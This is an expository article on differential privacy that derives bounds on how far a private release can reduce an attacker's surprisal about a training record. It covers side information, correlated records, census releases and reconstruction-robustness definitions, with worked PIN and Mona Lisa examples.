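# Bounding the reconstruction of training records from differentially private releases: surprisal and side information

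## Differential privacy, reconstruction and surprisal

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Statistical agencies and technology companies use it to publish averages, tables and trained machine-learning models without exposing the people whose records they used. An attacker may still try to work out someone's record from the publication, which is called reconstruction. Differential privacy limits how much the publication can help, but the attacker's chances also depend on what they already knew. Surprisal quantifies this prior knowledge by measuring how unlikely the attacker thought the true record was before seeing the publication.

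Before differential privacy, data holders mostly relied on removing names to protect people. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes privacy breaches from this period. *The New York Times* identified people in search logs released by AOL, two researchers identified people in Netflix data, and others reconstructed individual census records from published tables. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity*, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. Buyers of differential privacy software still have trouble judging what protection it provides. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, offers them advice and gives the example of a vendor who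 promises that re-identification will be impossible.

### The guarantee

A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that turns a dataset, with one record per person, into a release. The release is whatever the attacker gets to see. Dong and colleagues use the average cholesterol level of n people:

M(S) = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n + noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's level and small enough to leave the average useful.

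Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Some authors mean that one dataset has an extra record, others that one record replaces another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention may be worth only 2ε under the second, and anyone comparing two published figures has to check which convention each uses. With replacement, a mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible releases,

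Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The datasets are fixed here, and all the probability comes from the mechanism's randomness. The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a release. The limit is about 10% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 22,000 at ε = 10.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows why the allowance δ must be tiny, using a mechanism that picks one of the n people at random and prints that person's record. Changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it always publishes someone's record. The paper's own version of the guarantee requires δ below roughly ε²/n.

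The definition has several variants. Pure DP is the case δ = 0. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) defines zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), which has a single budget ρ and limits the Rényi divergence of each order α > 1, a kind of average of the probability ratio, to at most ρα. This variant suits Gaussian noise particularly well. Dong and colleagues introduced f-DP, whose guarantee is a curve that gives, for each false-alarm rate, the lowest miss rate any test can reach when using the release to tell two neighbouring datasets apart.

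The usual mechanism for neural networks is DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, for each example in a random batch and takes a step along the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits each example's influence, and adds Gaussian noise to the average before the step. An accounting procedure then totals the privacy loss over all steps. The total depends on the accounting method as well as on the training. For one setting with 10,000 steps, the paper's method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same amount of noise.

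All these variants are closed under post-processing, meaning that no computation on the release alone can weaken the guarantee. A reconstruction attack is such a computation, so these definitions can restrict attacks without referring to them.

### Three attacks

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested this attack on commercially trained classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, for which membership alone is sensitive.

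In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record, such as somebody's age, sex and ZIP code, uses the release to infer another part, such as their income or a disease. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) study this in *SoK* for synthetic tables, which contain artificial records that imitate a real dataset.

Reconstruction tries to recover the record itself, or a close enough version of it. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) recovered training images from classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used a second neural network that took the classifier's weights as input and output the missing image. Reconstruction overlaps with attribute inference. Golob and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably when the attacker fills in all the hidden columns, and Balle and colleagues treat attribute inference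 as reconstruction by someone who already knows the rest of the record.

Differential privacy most directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker considers two neighbouring datasets equally likely. Under pure DP, the release can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so at ε = 1 they go from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, and the attacker is right at most 2.72/3.72 = 73% of the time. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) give the general formula, e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and ask what it implies for an organisation worried about partial reconstruction of its users' records. The formula doesn't directly bound reconstruction, because it applies to a choice between two equally likely candidates. An attacker reconstructing a whole record faces an enormous number of candidates, usually with very uneven odds.

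An attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can also infer membership, as Balle and colleagues point out, by checking which of two candidate records is closer to the reconstruction. A mechanism that prevents membership inference therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction. The converse fails, which matters because many privacy budgets used in practice are large. At ε = 10, the membership formula allows up to 99.995% accuracy, but Balle and colleagues found that budgets too large to stop membership inference could still stop their reconstruction attacks.

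Even for a single attack goal, the risk bound derived from a privacy budget depends on the method of analysis. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much the state-level release of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, could add to an attacker's success rate at attribute inference. The upper bound is more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, 73 under a numerical analysis based on Rényi divergence, and 52 under the paper's own analysis, which is based on f-DP. All three bounds apply to the same release, so the smallest is the most informative.

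They add that for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the gain is below 0.001 points. Much of this apparent protection comes from the high baseline, which Kulynych and colleagues define as the success rate of the best guess without the release. For so rare a disease, the best guess is that the person does not have it. That guess is right 99.99% of the time, so no release could add more than 0.01 points. The people who do have the disease are the ones with something to lose, but they are so few that they barely affect a success rate calculated over everybody.

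### What the attacker knew already

The attacker's prior is the probability they give each possible record, or each possible dataset, before seeing the release, and the posterior is the updated probability after seeing it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the mechanism would produce this release given that candidate, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. Side information is everything the attacker knows apart from the release, whether from public records, the web, other releases or general knowledge of the population, and it enters through the prior.

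*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a staff survey that asks employees whether they feel supported. A manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered NO, and then sees noisy counts of the answers. If the counts satisfy pure DP with ε = 0.1, the manager's probability ends up between 48% and 52%. By the same formula, a manager who started at 90% would end up between 89% and 91%. The side information has not weakened the guarantee, since the release changes both managers' odds by a similarly small factor. But the second manager was nearly certain before seeing the counts and remains so afterwards.

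Kasiviswanathan and Smith use a study of smoking and lung disease to explain a limit on what anyone can promise about posteriors. An insurer that didn't know of the connection reads the study and raises the premiums of every smoker, including Alice. The insurer's beliefs about Alice have changed a great deal, but they would have changed just as much if she had not taken part. No useful release can prevent this. Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare the insurer's posterior with the one it would have reached if the mechanism had run without Alice's data.

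The other common remedy is to assume an informed attacker, who knows every record except the target's, knows how the mechanism works, and has a prior over the missing record. This attacker learns nothing new about the other participants from the release, so any change in the attacker's belief about the target must come from the target's own record. The idea dates back to the start of the field, when *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* used the phrase "informed adversaries".

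Balle and colleagues call the informed attacker unrealistic but use it because a defence that holds against it also holds against weaker attackers. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models (2026)* gives the argument for an attacker who sees only the release. An informed attacker could do anything that attacker does by ignoring the extra records.

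The argument gives a less informed attacker the same upper limit on success, but not always the same baseline. In a genetic dataset that includes identical twins, an informed attacker who knows one twin's record can guess the other's without any release, so a bound that starts from this attacker's baseline rules out little. A less informed attacker has a much lower baseline but may learn the shared genome from a release computed from both twins' records, and the guarantee for a single record does not cover their combined effect. Swanberg and colleagues therefore assume that the targets' records are independent of one another, and regard this as a requirement of differential privacy.

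### Surprisal

Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, measure the attacker's prior knowledge by surprisal. If X is the unknown quantity and x one particular value, the surprisal of x is

h(x) = −log Pr[X = x]

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, so the surprisal of the true one is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If an attacker learns three of the digits, ten candidates remain and the surprisal falls to 3.3 bits. In general, the surprisal of x given side information y is the negative logarithm of its conditional probability, h(x|y) = −log Pr[X = x | Y = y].

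Candidates need not be equally likely. If one person in fifty picked 1234 as a PIN, an attacker who knew this would have a surprisal of only 5.6 bits about such a person and rather more about most others. The attacker cannot tell which case applies without knowing the true PIN, so surprisal is for the analyst, who uses it afterwards to measure how far the attacker was from the truth at the start. Because surprisal is a logarithm, each piece of information subtracts from it. Three known digits remove 10 bits, while a pure DP release can remove at most ε in natural-log units, or about 1.4 bits at ε = 1.

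Entropy is the average surprisal over all values, weighted by their probabilities. For the random PIN, entropy equals surprisal because every value has the same surprisal. For the rare disease, the attacker's surprisal is 13.3 bits about a person who has it and almost zero about a person who does not. The entropy is about 0.0015 bits because almost everyone is healthy.

Averages can mislead about side information in the same way. Suppose a leak exposes the PINs of one customer in a hundred, and the attacker knows whose they are. The average uncertainty about a customer's PIN drops only from 13.3 bits to 13.2, but for the exposed customers it drops to zero. This is why Kaplan and colleagues reject conditional entropy and mutual information (the average amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) as ways to tell whether the attacker already knew a particular record. Kasiviswanathan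 and Smith had made a related objection to definitions of privacy. Their mechanism that prints one random person's record also passes a test based on mutual information.

Entropy remains useful when the claim is about an average. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy (2026)* gives a lower bound on the attacker's mean squared error, and the target's entropy is the natural measure of how much there is to learn in that setting.

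### Proofs, attacks and observations

A proof bounds the success of every attack, including those not yet invented, provided that its assumptions hold, such as independent records or a particular prior, and that the mechanism is implemented correctly. The bound may also be far above anything an attacker could achieve, as the three figures for the census release show.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on what an adversary can reconstruct. If it beats a proven upper bound, either the implementation has a fault or one of the assumptions does not hold. A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Swanberg and colleagues note that DP-SGD with budgets between 10² and 10⁹ has defeated the best reconstruction attacks, but a better attack could succeed, and the results may not carry over to another model or dataset.

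Reconstruction scores also need careful interpretation. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of producing synthetic or de-identified tables. Reconstruction improved as the budget rose to about ε = 10 and then levelled off. A further hundredfold increase changed the score by about one point for most of the private generators. The researchers attribute this plateau to the limited structure the generators can represent, so it is weak evidence of what a budget of 1,000 would permit in a more flexible model. The same attacks kept much of their success on people who were not in the data. The attackers had largely learned how attributes are related in the population, as the insurer did with smoking.

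Observations of released systems show what can happen without a privacy guarantee. Kaplan and colleagues begin with the extraction of credit card numbers from language models. Such a case proves that a leak is possible, but without a privacy budget there is no bound to compare it with, and it is often unclear what the attacker already knew. In the targeted version of the attack, as Balle and colleagues describe it, the attacker already knew the text that preceded the secret.

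## Proof: how far a private release can lower surprisal

A pure DP release can lower an informed attacker's surprisal by at most ε/ln 2 bits, or about 1.44ε. The proof is a short application of Bayes' rule. It assumes nothing about the attacker's method or computing power, because no analysis of a release can do better than the Bayesian posterior.

### Deriving the bound

The informed attacker knows all the other records, so each candidate z for the missing record completes one possible dataset. Write π(z) for the attacker's prior probability of z, and p for the prior probability of the true record x. Write P(y|z) for the probability that the mechanism produces the release y from the dataset that z completes. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the true record:

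P(x|y) = p·P(y|x) / (p·P(y|x) + Σ π(z)·P(y|z))

The sum runs over all the false candidates. Any two of these datasets are neighbours, since they differ only in the target's record. Pure DP therefore guarantees that P(y|z) is at least e^(−ε)·P(y|x) for every false candidate. The prior probabilities of the false candidates add up to 1 − p, so the whole sum is at least (1 − p)·e^(−ε)·P(y|x). Putting this into the denominator and cancelling P(y|x) leaves

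P(x|y) ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−ε)) = e^ε·p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)·p)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about surprisal:

surprisal after ≥ surprisal before − ε/ln 2 + log₂(1 + (e^ε − 1)·p)

The last term is never negative, which gives the limit of 1.44ε bits. It is negligible when p is tiny and grows as the attacker approaches certainty, so the bound on the remaining surprisal never drops below zero. Equivalently, the release multiplies the odds on the true record by at most e^ε.

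Swanberg and colleagues arrive at the same formula for each target in an attack on many people at once, and Kaplan and colleagues use the same kind of factor in a proof about noisy averages.

Some mechanisms reach the bound. Suppose a mechanism prints a customer's true four-digit PIN with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9,999), and otherwise prints one of the 9,999 wrong PINs at random. Changing the true PIN changes the probability of any printout by at most a factor of e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure DP. If it prints the true PIN, an attacker who thought all PINs equally likely has exactly the posterior in the formula. If it prints a wrong one, the release misleads the attacker, whose surprisal about the true PIN rises from 13.3 bits to 15.0 at ε = 10.

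### The PIN example

Suppose a bank publishes a statistic that depends on its customers' PINs, and an attacker knows every PIN except one. If the unknown PIN is equally likely to be any of 10,000 values, p is 1/10,000. If the attacker has seen the customer type three of the digits, p is 1/10. The table gives the highest posterior the bound allows and the surprisal that must remain.

| ε | No digits known: posterior | Bits left | Three digits known: posterior | Bits left |
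|---|---|---|---|---|
| no release | 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.00027 | 11.8 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0146 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |

At ε = 5, an attacker who knew none of the digits has less than a 1.5% chance of guessing the PIN, while one who knew three could be up to 94% sure of it. In both cases the release multiplies the odds by at most 148, and knowing the three digits affects the calculation only through p.

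An attacker can reach even odds on the true record only if ε is at least ln((1 − p)/p). This threshold is 9.2 for the full PIN and 2.2 when three digits are known. For small p, it is almost exactly the attacker's surprisal in natural-log units, so the budget needed to expose a record grows with the record's surprisal. A record with 100 bits of surprisal needs an ε of about 69. In membership inference, the attacker starts with one bit of surprisal, and even a small ε raises their chances above one half. This is one reason budgets too large to stop membership inference can still stop reconstruction.

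In the census example, p is again 1/10,000 for a person who has the rare disease. Under pure DP with the same ε of 10.6, the bound would let the attacker's probability that one particular patient has the disease rise from 0.01% to 80%, even though Kulynych and colleagues found almost no gain in the success rate across the whole population. The census mechanism does not satisfy pure DP, so the 80% figure does not apply to it.

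### Noise the attacker cannot see

The derivation uses P(y|z), the mechanism's probability of producing y when the attacker has no information about its random choices. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly in its analysis of the 2020 US census, requiring the attacker's prior to be independent of the mechanism's randomness. The attacker may know everything else about the mechanism, including its source code. For the 2010 census, by contrast, the Census Bureau swapped some households' data and kept the swapping rate secret.

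If side information depends on the noise, the bound fails completely. An attacker who learns the seed of the random number generator can subtract the noise from a published total, then subtract the records they know to get the target's record. Reusing noise has the same effect. If a bank publishes a total plus noise, and later publishes twice the total plus the same noise, the difference between the two is the exact total.

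When each release uses fresh noise, the privacy budgets add. The posterior after the first release becomes the prior for the second, which can multiply the odds by another factor of e^ε. Ten releases at ε = 1 may therefore raise an attacker's chance of naming the PIN from 0.01% to 69%, as much as one release at ε = 10 could. The budgets still add if the data holder chooses each statistic after seeing the earlier results, as long as every release stays within its own budget.

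The total is an upper bound, and releases often fall short of it. Kifer and colleagues consider a mechanism that reports whether a woman called Jessie has cancer, but flips the answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Suppose it answers twice, with ε = 1 each time. Both answers are right 53% of the time, and the odds on the truth then rise by the full factor of e², about 7.4. The answers contradict each other 39% of the time, which leaves the odds unchanged. Both are wrong the remaining 7% of the time, which lowers the odds on the truth.

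The census used zCDP, whose budget ρ is also additive. The total was 2.63, with 2.56 for counts of people and 0.07 for counts of housing units, spread over tables for areas from the whole country down to single blocks. How much of that total matters depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Kifer and colleagues consider an attacker who is unsure only which of a known group of neighbouring blocks Jessie lives in. Moving her to another block in the group would leave the county and state tables unchanged, so only the block-level tables count, and their share of the budget is about 0.11.

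### Releases that break the bound

When δ is above zero, the bound no longer applies to every release, so any claim about surprisal must allow for exceptions. For example, a mechanism that prints one randomly chosen person's record has ε = 0 but removes all surprisal about that person.

The probability of such an exception can be larger than δ, and Kifer and colleagues warn that the two are commonly confused. For example, by their formulas, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to a count satisfies differential privacy with ε = 3 and δ = 0.0015. But the release favours the true record by a factor of more than e³ about 0.62% of the time, which is about four times δ. δ does limit the probability of a release that would be impossible under a neighbouring dataset and so rules that dataset out with certainty. Gaussian noise never produces such a release, since it can turn any count into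 any number.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove a guarantee that does allow for exceptions. An attacker's conclusions with and without each person's data are close for all n people at once, except with probability at most 4√(nδ). For a million people and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this bound is 4%. Even a very small δ can therefore leave a noticeable probability that the theorem doesn't cover, although the real failure rate of a given mechanism may be much lower.

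Their guarantee also assumes that the data come from the attacker's own prior. An example by Dwork and McSherry, described here in Kifer and colleagues' version, shows why this assumption is needed. A dataset holds 100 people, including Jessie, and all of them are Hispanic. The attacker is wrongly certain that none of the other 99 is Hispanic, and thinks there is a 1% chance that Jessie is. A count of the Hispanic people, with Gaussian noise added, comes out at 101.3. Under the attacker's prior the true count must be 0 or 1, and 1 is e^100.8 times more likely to produce 101.3 because it requires slightly less noise. The attacker becomes almost certain that Jessie is Hispanic, and the surprisal of that fact falls by 6.6 bits, to nearly zero. Kifer and colleagues regard this as a perceived breach, because a sensible attacker who saw 101.3 would conclude that the prior was wrong. Pure DP rules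 out even this kind of breach, since its bound holds for every prior and every release.

### Correlated records

If an attacker does not know the other records, the probability of the release for each candidate z is an average over the possible sets of other records, weighted by how likely each set is if the target's record is z. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, show why independence matters. If the target's record is independent of the others, the weights are the same for every z. Changing z then changes each term in the average by at most a factor of e^ε, so the average changes by at most that factor too, and the bound still holds. If the records are correlated, the weights also change with z, and a guarantee about changing one record does not limit the effect of the changing weights.

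The simplest example is Athena, whose identical twin Adina always has the same data. Moving from one candidate for Athena's record to another therefore changes two records, so the release can multiply the odds by up to e^(2ε). If all n people in the dataset are clones of Athena, the limit is e^(nε). The two-record limit also applies to a couple who use one PIN for both their accounts. At ε = 5, an attacker who knows neither record could reach a probability of 69% for the correct PIN, compared with 1.5% under the single-record bound.

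Ghosh and Kleinberg also bound the privacy loss when people's records are correlated but not identical. They measure one person's influence on another by how much changing the first person's record can change the probabilities for the second's, with everyone else's held fixed. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − g, the release can change the odds by a factor of at most e^(2ε/g). With g = 0.5, the exponent is 4ε instead of ε, and as g approaches zero, this bound grows indefinitely. In a family tree where each child's data tends to match the parent's, the loss really can grow in proportion to ε/g, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

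Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that when records are positively correlated in a sufficiently strong sense, the worst-case mechanism is a sum with Laplace noise, one of the most common private mechanisms. This is because correlated records push the sum in the same direction. If Athena's relatives are more likely to have a 1 when she does, the total shifts by several units when her record changes, but the noise is only large enough to hide a shift of one.

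### Learning about the population

Even unrelated people's records can be correlated under an attacker's prior. The insurer in Kasiviswanathan and Smith's example does not know whether smoking causes lung disease. Every patient's record is evidence about that question, and the answer is evidence about Alice, who smokes. So the records are correlated under the insurer's prior, even if the patients fell ill independently. The same is true for any attacker who is unsure about the population. Kaplan and colleagues therefore allow side information about the population as well as about the dataset.

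The resulting drop in surprisal can be far larger than 1.44ε bits. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice earns €10,000 more than the average in her city, but knows only that the average is between €20,000 and €70,000. To the nearest €100, that leaves about 500 possibilities for Alice's income, or 9 bits of surprisal. The city then publishes the average income of a million residents under pure DP with ε = 0.1. If incomes are capped at €200,000, this requires Laplace noise with a scale of only €2. The attacker learns the average almost exactly and adds €10,000, which removes nearly all of the 9 bits. The bound for independent records is 0.14 bits. Alice's own record changes the average by at most 20 cents, and the attack works equally well if she was never in the data.

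In the 1970s the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that this is impossible. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith report it, no mechanism that provides non-trivial information about a dataset can keep the attacker's posterior close to the prior for every possible prior. The example of Alice's income shows how side information can defeat such a mechanism. For almost any useful fact a release might reveal, there could be an attacker who needs only that fact to work out somebody's secret.

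One could restrict the priors, as Ghosh and Kleinberg do. Kifer and colleagues object that people will never agree on which priors to allow, and that later discoveries may make today's choice obsolete. They also question whether Dalenius's goal was desirable. A large study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 established the link between smoking and cancer. A rule that compares posterior with prior would count that study as a breach of privacy even for smokers born after it ended.

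### What the record itself adds

The usual reply to Dwork and Naor is to compare the attacker's posterior with the one they would have reached without Alice's data. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) first formulated this idea explicitly, building on work by Dwork and McSherry. Kasiviswanathan and Smith developed it in full. They imagine a second world in which the mechanism runs on the same data with a fixed default in place of Alice's record, and the attacker knows about the replacement. The attacker has the same prior and sees the same release in both worlds. If the mechanism satisfies pure DP, the two posterior probabilities of any given dataset differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), whatever the prior and however the records are correlated.

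The factor is e^(2ε) because replacing the record can change both the numerator and the denominator in Bayes' rule by e^ε. Kifer and colleagues reduce it to e^ε, for the probability of any given value of Alice's record, by replacing her record with a random draw instead of a default. The draw uses the probabilities that the attacker would give her possible records after seeing everyone else's. The attacker then considers each release equally likely whether it uses Alice's real record or the substitute, so the denominators are equal and only the numerators differ. They could not delete the record because the Census Bureau had already published the exact population, 331,449,281, and the count would have revealed that someone was missing.

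The surprisal of Alice's true record is at most 1.44ε bits lower for an attacker who sees the real release than for one who sees the same release in the world with the substitute. An informed attacker learns nothing about Alice in the world with the substitute, as Kifer and colleagues show, so their posterior there equals their prior, and this is the bound from the start of the section. For any other attacker, the bound is measured from their posterior in the world with the substitute, which may differ from their prior. The 9 bits that the attacker gained about Alice's income don't count against the release, because the attacker would have gained them without her record.

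This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) states that the original guarantee is meaningful only for independent records, and Swanberg and colleagues take a similar view, while Kifer and colleagues allow any correlations between records. These positions concern different limits. Independence, or something close to it, is needed to limit everything an attacker can learn about Alice from a release, but not to limit what her own record adds.

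The right question depends on the case, and the twins are a hard case. By Ghosh and Kleinberg's measure, a release can multiply the odds about Athena by e^(2ε). If a default record replaced hers, the attacker could still multiply them by e^ε using Adina's record alone. With a random substitute, the comparison shows no loss of privacy, because Adina's record determines Athena's and the substitute is therefore always identical to the record it replaces. For smoking, it seems reasonable to treat whatever follows from other people's data as general knowledge, but this is much harder to justify for a genome that an attacker can recover only because two sisters took part.

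A data holder can protect the twins together by tightening the budget, which *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* describes as a popular solution for correlated data. Running the mechanism at ε/2 limits the combined effect of both records to ε but doubles the Laplace noise. The method becomes useless as the group grows. To hide the link between smoking and cancer from the insurer, a study of a million people would have to protect all of them as one group. At a joint budget of ε = 1, each person's share would be a millionth, and a count of the cancer cases would carry noise on the order of a million.

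## Constructed examples: what a reconstruction should be compared with

The bound on surprisal applies to releases that satisfy differential privacy. Many releases don't, and an analyst then needs some other way to tell a reconstruction from a guess that anyone could have made. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, suspect that no single definition can do this in every case. They look instead for conditions that are enough to make a release safe, and test them on small invented datasets where the right verdict seems obvious. (For judging one particular attack on one particular model, they propose a separate test based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text.)

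Every definition below compares the attacker's success with a baseline. They differ in what the baseline is.

### The best fixed guess

Balle and colleagues proposed a definition called reconstruction robustness. An informed attacker has a prior over the missing record Z, sees the release, and outputs a guess z. The analyst chooses an error measure and a threshold η, and any guess with an error of at most η counts as a reconstruction. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction-robust for that prior if, for every attack and every possible set of other records,

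Pr[error(Z, z) ≤ η] ≤ γ

Whether a given γ is reassuring depends on how well the attacker could have done without the release. Balle and colleagues measure this by the success rate of the best fixed guess:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[error(Z, z₀) ≤ η]

For exact matches in the PIN example, κ is 1/10,000, or 1/50 if one customer in fifty uses 1234. Differential privacy limits how far γ can be from κ, and the limit depends on the variant of DP.

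The strength of the definition depends on which priors it covers. Suppose the attacker has only two candidates for the record, and one is e^ε times as likely as the other. The best fixed guess is the likelier candidate. If seeing the release never improves on the success rate of that guess, the release never makes the less likely candidate the better guess, so it never multiplies that candidate's odds by more than e^ε. Balle and colleagues prove that a mechanism that passes this test for every pair of candidates satisfies pure DP with budget ε. The definition can be much weaker if it covers only a single prior.

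### The Mona Lisa

Cohen and colleagues restate reconstruction robustness for whole datasets. A dataset S comes from a known distribution, and the attacker sees the release and outputs z. The analyst decides what it means for z to match a dataset. It could mean that z is close to one of the images in it, or that z is a list of 100 images of which at least one is close. With T standing for a fresh dataset from the same distribution, the condition is

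Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · max over z* of Pr[z* matches T] + δ

Here ε and δ only say how far the attacker may exceed the baseline, and the mechanism need not satisfy differential privacy.

Suppose that each image in the dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2, and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. If there are twenty images, at least one is the Mona Lisa with probability 0.999999. An attacker who always answers "the Mona Lisa" has reconstructed nothing, and the definition handles this correctly because its baseline, the best fixed guess, does equally well. But the baseline's success probability is so close to 1 that no attack can exceed it by more than one in a million. A mechanism that publishes all twenty images therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even though it exposes about ten private photographs.

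The original version, with a single target record, works somewhat better. The best fixed guess is right half the time, so a release that exposes the record doubles the attacker's success. But a rule that allows success to double would still permit it, even though the release removes all of the surprisal for a citizen whose photograph the attacker had one chance in 20 million of guessing.

The problem with both versions is that each uses a single baseline for every guess. The Mona Lisa determines that baseline, so an attacker who recovers a private photograph has to beat it too.

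### A threshold for trivial guesses

An obvious repair is to give each guess its own baseline, namely the probability that the same guess would match a fresh dataset. Cohen and colleagues try a definition in which the attacker scores only if this probability is at most some threshold τ. A mechanism is safe if no attacker scores with probability above a limit β:

Pr[z matches S, and z would match a fresh T with probability at most τ] ≤ β

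This works for the mixture of photographs. If there are 10 million citizens, a particular citizen's photograph appears in a fresh set of twenty images with probability about one in a million. With τ = 0.01, the private photograph counts and the Mona Lisa doesn't.

Choosing τ and β for other datasets is difficult. Suppose half of all datasets contain only private photographs, and the other half are the same except that the Mona Lisa replaces one photograph. "The Mona Lisa" now matches a fresh dataset with probability 1/2, so τ must be below 1/2 to exclude it. It also makes sense to set β close to zero, since recovering a private photograph should be rare.

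Next, consider a dataset of n random bits, where the attacker must pick one position and guess its bit. Any such guess matches a fresh dataset with probability 1/2. If τ is below 1/2, no guess counts, so a mechanism that publishes every bit is classified as safe. If τ is 1/2 or more, every guess counts, including "the first bit is 1", which is right half the time without any release. β must then be at least 1/2, because otherwise a mechanism that publishes nothing is classified as unsafe.

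Both numbers must be below 1/2 for the photographs and at least 1/2 for the bits. An analyst could choose them separately for each dataset, but would first have to decide which guesses are trivial there, and the definition was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### The attacker as its own baseline

Cohen and colleagues avoid the threshold with a definition they call Narcissus resiliency, after the figure in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. The attacker sees a release from S and outputs z. The analyst then scores the same z twice, once against S and once against a fresh dataset T that played no part in the release. The mechanism is resilient if, for every attacker and every distribution in a chosen family,

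Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ

To break this condition, an attacker must produce something that is right about the real dataset but would usually be wrong about another. The table compares the two baselines for the mixture of photographs and for the random bits.

| Attacker's output | Matches the real dataset | Best fixed guess | Same output matches a fresh dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
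| "The Mona Lisa" | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| A private photograph exposed by the release | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| A blind guess at one random bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One random bit exposed by the release | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The private photograph now stands out by a factor of a million, so the mechanism that publishes everything fails unless ε is about 14 or δ is close to 1. The random bits need no special settings either. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker may guess one bit correctly at most 55% of the time.

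Attackers also have a reason to submit a blank page when they have found nothing. Suppose a release exposes a private photograph only 1% of the time. If the attacker submits the Mona Lisa the rest of the time, the attack matches the real dataset almost always and a fresh one 99% of the time. These rates are so close that the release looks harmless. If the attacker submits a blank page instead, the attack matches the real dataset 1% of the time and a fresh one only once in 100 million. The attack then succeeds less often overall, but it reveals the leak, provided that δ is below 1%.

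The analyst still has to choose what counts as a match. Guessing one random bit succeeds half the time, so no attack can do more than twice as well as guessing. Differential privacy allows that doubling at ε = 0.7 or above, so even a mechanism that publishes all the bits passes the one-bit test. If the attacker must name ten bits correctly, the baseline falls to 1 in 1,024, and success is limited to 0.27% at ε = 1. The same mechanism fails this test badly because it lets the attacker succeed every time.

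Swanberg and colleagues also give each guess its own baseline in their bound for pure DP mechanisms. For a single image from the mixture at ε = 1, an attacker who answers "the Mona Lisa" after the release is right with probability at most 73%, and one who names a particular citizen's photograph is right with probability at most about 1 in 7 million. So the choice of baseline matters most for mechanisms without such a guarantee, and for anyone judging an attack on them.

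### Membership inference and differential privacy as special cases

Narcissus resiliency becomes other known definitions when the analyst changes what counts as a match. For membership inference, the attacker outputs a rule that labels any record "in" or "out". The analyst picks a random record from the dataset and counts a match if the rule labels it "in". The score against S is then the rate at which the attacker recognises members, and the score against T is the false-alarm rate. With ε = 0, resiliency means the two rates differ by at most δ, which is a standard definition of security against membership inference. The bound also covers a rule that is wrong more often than right, because reversing every label gives a rule that is right more often than wrong.

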